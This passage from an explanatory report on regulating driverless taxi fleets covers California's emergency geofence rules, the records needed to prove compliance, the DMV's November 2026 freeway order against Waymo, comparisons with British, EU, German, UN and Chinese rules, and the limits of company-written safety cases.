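The message may be hard for software to use. An official can identify the place by address, junction, coordinates or any other customary method, and must say how long the order will initially last. "Two blocks around the fire on Mission Street" might be clear to a local driver, but a program has to turn it into a boundary on a map. A language model could help, though an operator would need to test how often it draws the wrong boundary and whether it accepts forged messages.

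The rules also require companies to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. Waymo's line fell far short of that during the San Francisco power cut.

### Records that would prove compliance

California requires regular reports on collisions, miles driven and cars stuck in traffic lanes, but not a specific log of emergency geofences. The DMV can ask for records about a particular emergency, so a company needs to have kept them. These would be the most useful:

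| What the company needs to show | Records |
|---|---|
| When the message arrived | The original message, with the sender's time and the company's |
| Whether the software understood it | The boundary on the map, the duration and any extension |
| Whether the fleet received directions in time | The time of the instruction to each car and of the car's acknowledgement |
| Whether cars left and stayed out | Every car's position until the order expired |
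| Whether the dispatcher obeyed the order | Every trip that it assigned, blocked or rerouted because of the order |

Suppose a message arrives at 6:00, when 12 cars are inside the area. At 6:01 the dispatcher tells those 12 to leave, and all of them are out by 6:06. But at 6:04 a thirteenth car drives in.

If the log shows that the dispatcher sent instructions only to the 12 cars inside the area, the company failed to tell the rest of its fleet to avoid it. If the thirteenth car received the instruction and entered anyway, the company met the two-minute deadline but has a fault in its route planner or driving system. These cases would look the same in a log that recorded only "geofence activated, 6:01".

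The company's own log should not be the only evidence. The emergency centre has a record of when it sent the message, and crews at the scene may have noted which cars were still there.

### The freeway order

The DMV used its new powers on 11 November 2026 to bar Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. The department said the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

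Under the rules, an imminent hazard exists when a severe injury is substantially likely before the DMV can finish investigating. The DMV can therefore impose a restriction before anyone is hurt. A company can request a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

To have the order lifted, Waymo must show that it has taken effective corrective action. CBS News reported that the department wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The rules require the company to submit data on how it has dealt with the deficiencies but don't specify how many miles or closures the data must cover.

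Waymo has continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). If its cars handled 3,000 independent closures correctly in these tests, Waymo could claim with 95% confidence that they enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures. It would also have to report every specialist takeover, because the car might otherwise have driven into the closure.

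The stated conditions concern what the cars detect, so Waymo could in principle meet them without improving its closure data. Requiring evidence on both would be better, because a car that avoids a closed ramp thanks to good data doesn't have to recognise the cones.

The dates of the incidents are unclear. A DMV spokesman told Kelety that three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November and that another tried to pass police vehicles the next day. Accounts of Waymo's recall put what appear to be the same incidents on 9 and 10 November. Waymo made a change on 6 November to keep its cars away from closed lanes. If the later dates are right, that change failed within days, but on the earlier dates, the three cars entered the construction zone before Waymo had made it.

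The DMV could have gone further. Its rules allow it to immediately suspend any cars under an open federal recall of their driving system, and Waymo's November recall covers its entire driverless fleet. The department restricted only freeway driving, so service on city streets continued.

### Rules in other countries

Other governments divide responsibility between manufacturers and fleet operators in different ways.

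Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to regulating the operator separately. One company is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself, and a licensed operator oversees journeys with nobody in charge on board, which includes detecting and responding to problems. Most of the details depend on further regulations, and the government has aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The Act's safety benchmark is a careful and competent human driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver used in Waymo's comparisons.

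Under the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, an authority must approve a fully automated vehicle model's driving system and the manufacturer's process for managing safety before the manufacturer can sell the model. National governments decide where such vehicles may operate and under what conditions. Germany's 2021 law, for example, requires officials to approve each operating area and requires a technical supervisor who can deactivate a vehicle remotely.

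The United Nations regulation adopted in June 2026 also places its main duty on manufacturers. Countries that apply it still need their own rules for taxi services and traffic.

China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines for operators in late 2023. With a city government's consent, a fully driverless taxi service can use remote safety staff instead of people in the cars, but it needs at least one for every three cars. The 200-car fleet would need 67 on duty. Waymo had about one helper for every 43 cars in February 2026, though their job is not identical to that of China's remote safety staff. A ratio like China's could prevent the kind of backlog that formed in San Francisco, but it would not have helped in Wuhan if the cars there lost contact with everyone.

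Britain's operator licence seems the most natural place for a duty about dispatch, because a regulator could make one company responsible for both assigning trips and dealing with the consequences. Regulators can more easily overlook a dispatcher run by another company when the rules focus on the manufacturer.

### Companies that write their own safety cases

The main criticism of safety cases is that the company seeking approval writes the argument and chooses the evidence. Its engineers may believe the system is safe, look for evidence that confirms this and stop when they have enough. For the claim about closed areas, they could present an impressive proof of the runtime check alongside data from a month with few closures.

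In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. Haddon-Cave also criticised the company acting as independent adviser, which had not prevented these failures.

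Supporters of safety cases argue that outsiders rarely know enough about a system to write one. A written case also gives critics specific assumptions to challenge, unlike a general assurance that the cars are safe. These are good reasons for the company to write the first version, but that version still needs a demanding reviewer to be reliable.

An independent assessor can be that reader, but only if they can see more than the evidence the company chose. For the closure list, the assessor could pick 300 closures at random from the work crews' records and check what information the dispatcher had about each one. If the list was wrong for one closure in 100, the sample would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one error. Neither Uber's process nor California's requires a test like this.

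As another safeguard, companies can publish safety performance indicators, with thresholds fixed in advance, so that outsiders can see when a claim has failed. The definitions need as much scrutiny as the figures. California's reports on stuck cars count only those that someone had to retrieve or drive away, so they would include fewer than 64 of the 1,593 stops that Waymo logged in the San Francisco power cut. They would omit a car that blocked an ambulance and then drove on by itself.

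A regulator that can restrict part of a service can also limit the harm from a bad safety case. If the evidence for freeway driving proves inadequate, the regulator can bar the fleet from freeways and let the rest of the service continue, without deciding whether the whole case is sound. But regulators can usually act this way only after something has gone wrong. Waymo's cars, for example, had been entering closed parts of freeways since April by the time of the November order.

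The same powers could help when several companies each keep to their own limits but together put too many cars in one district. California's DMV can reduce the number of cars a company runs in an area, so it could bring the total down. But the rules provide for such reductions as a response to a problem, so the first one might come only after the cars had blocked the district.
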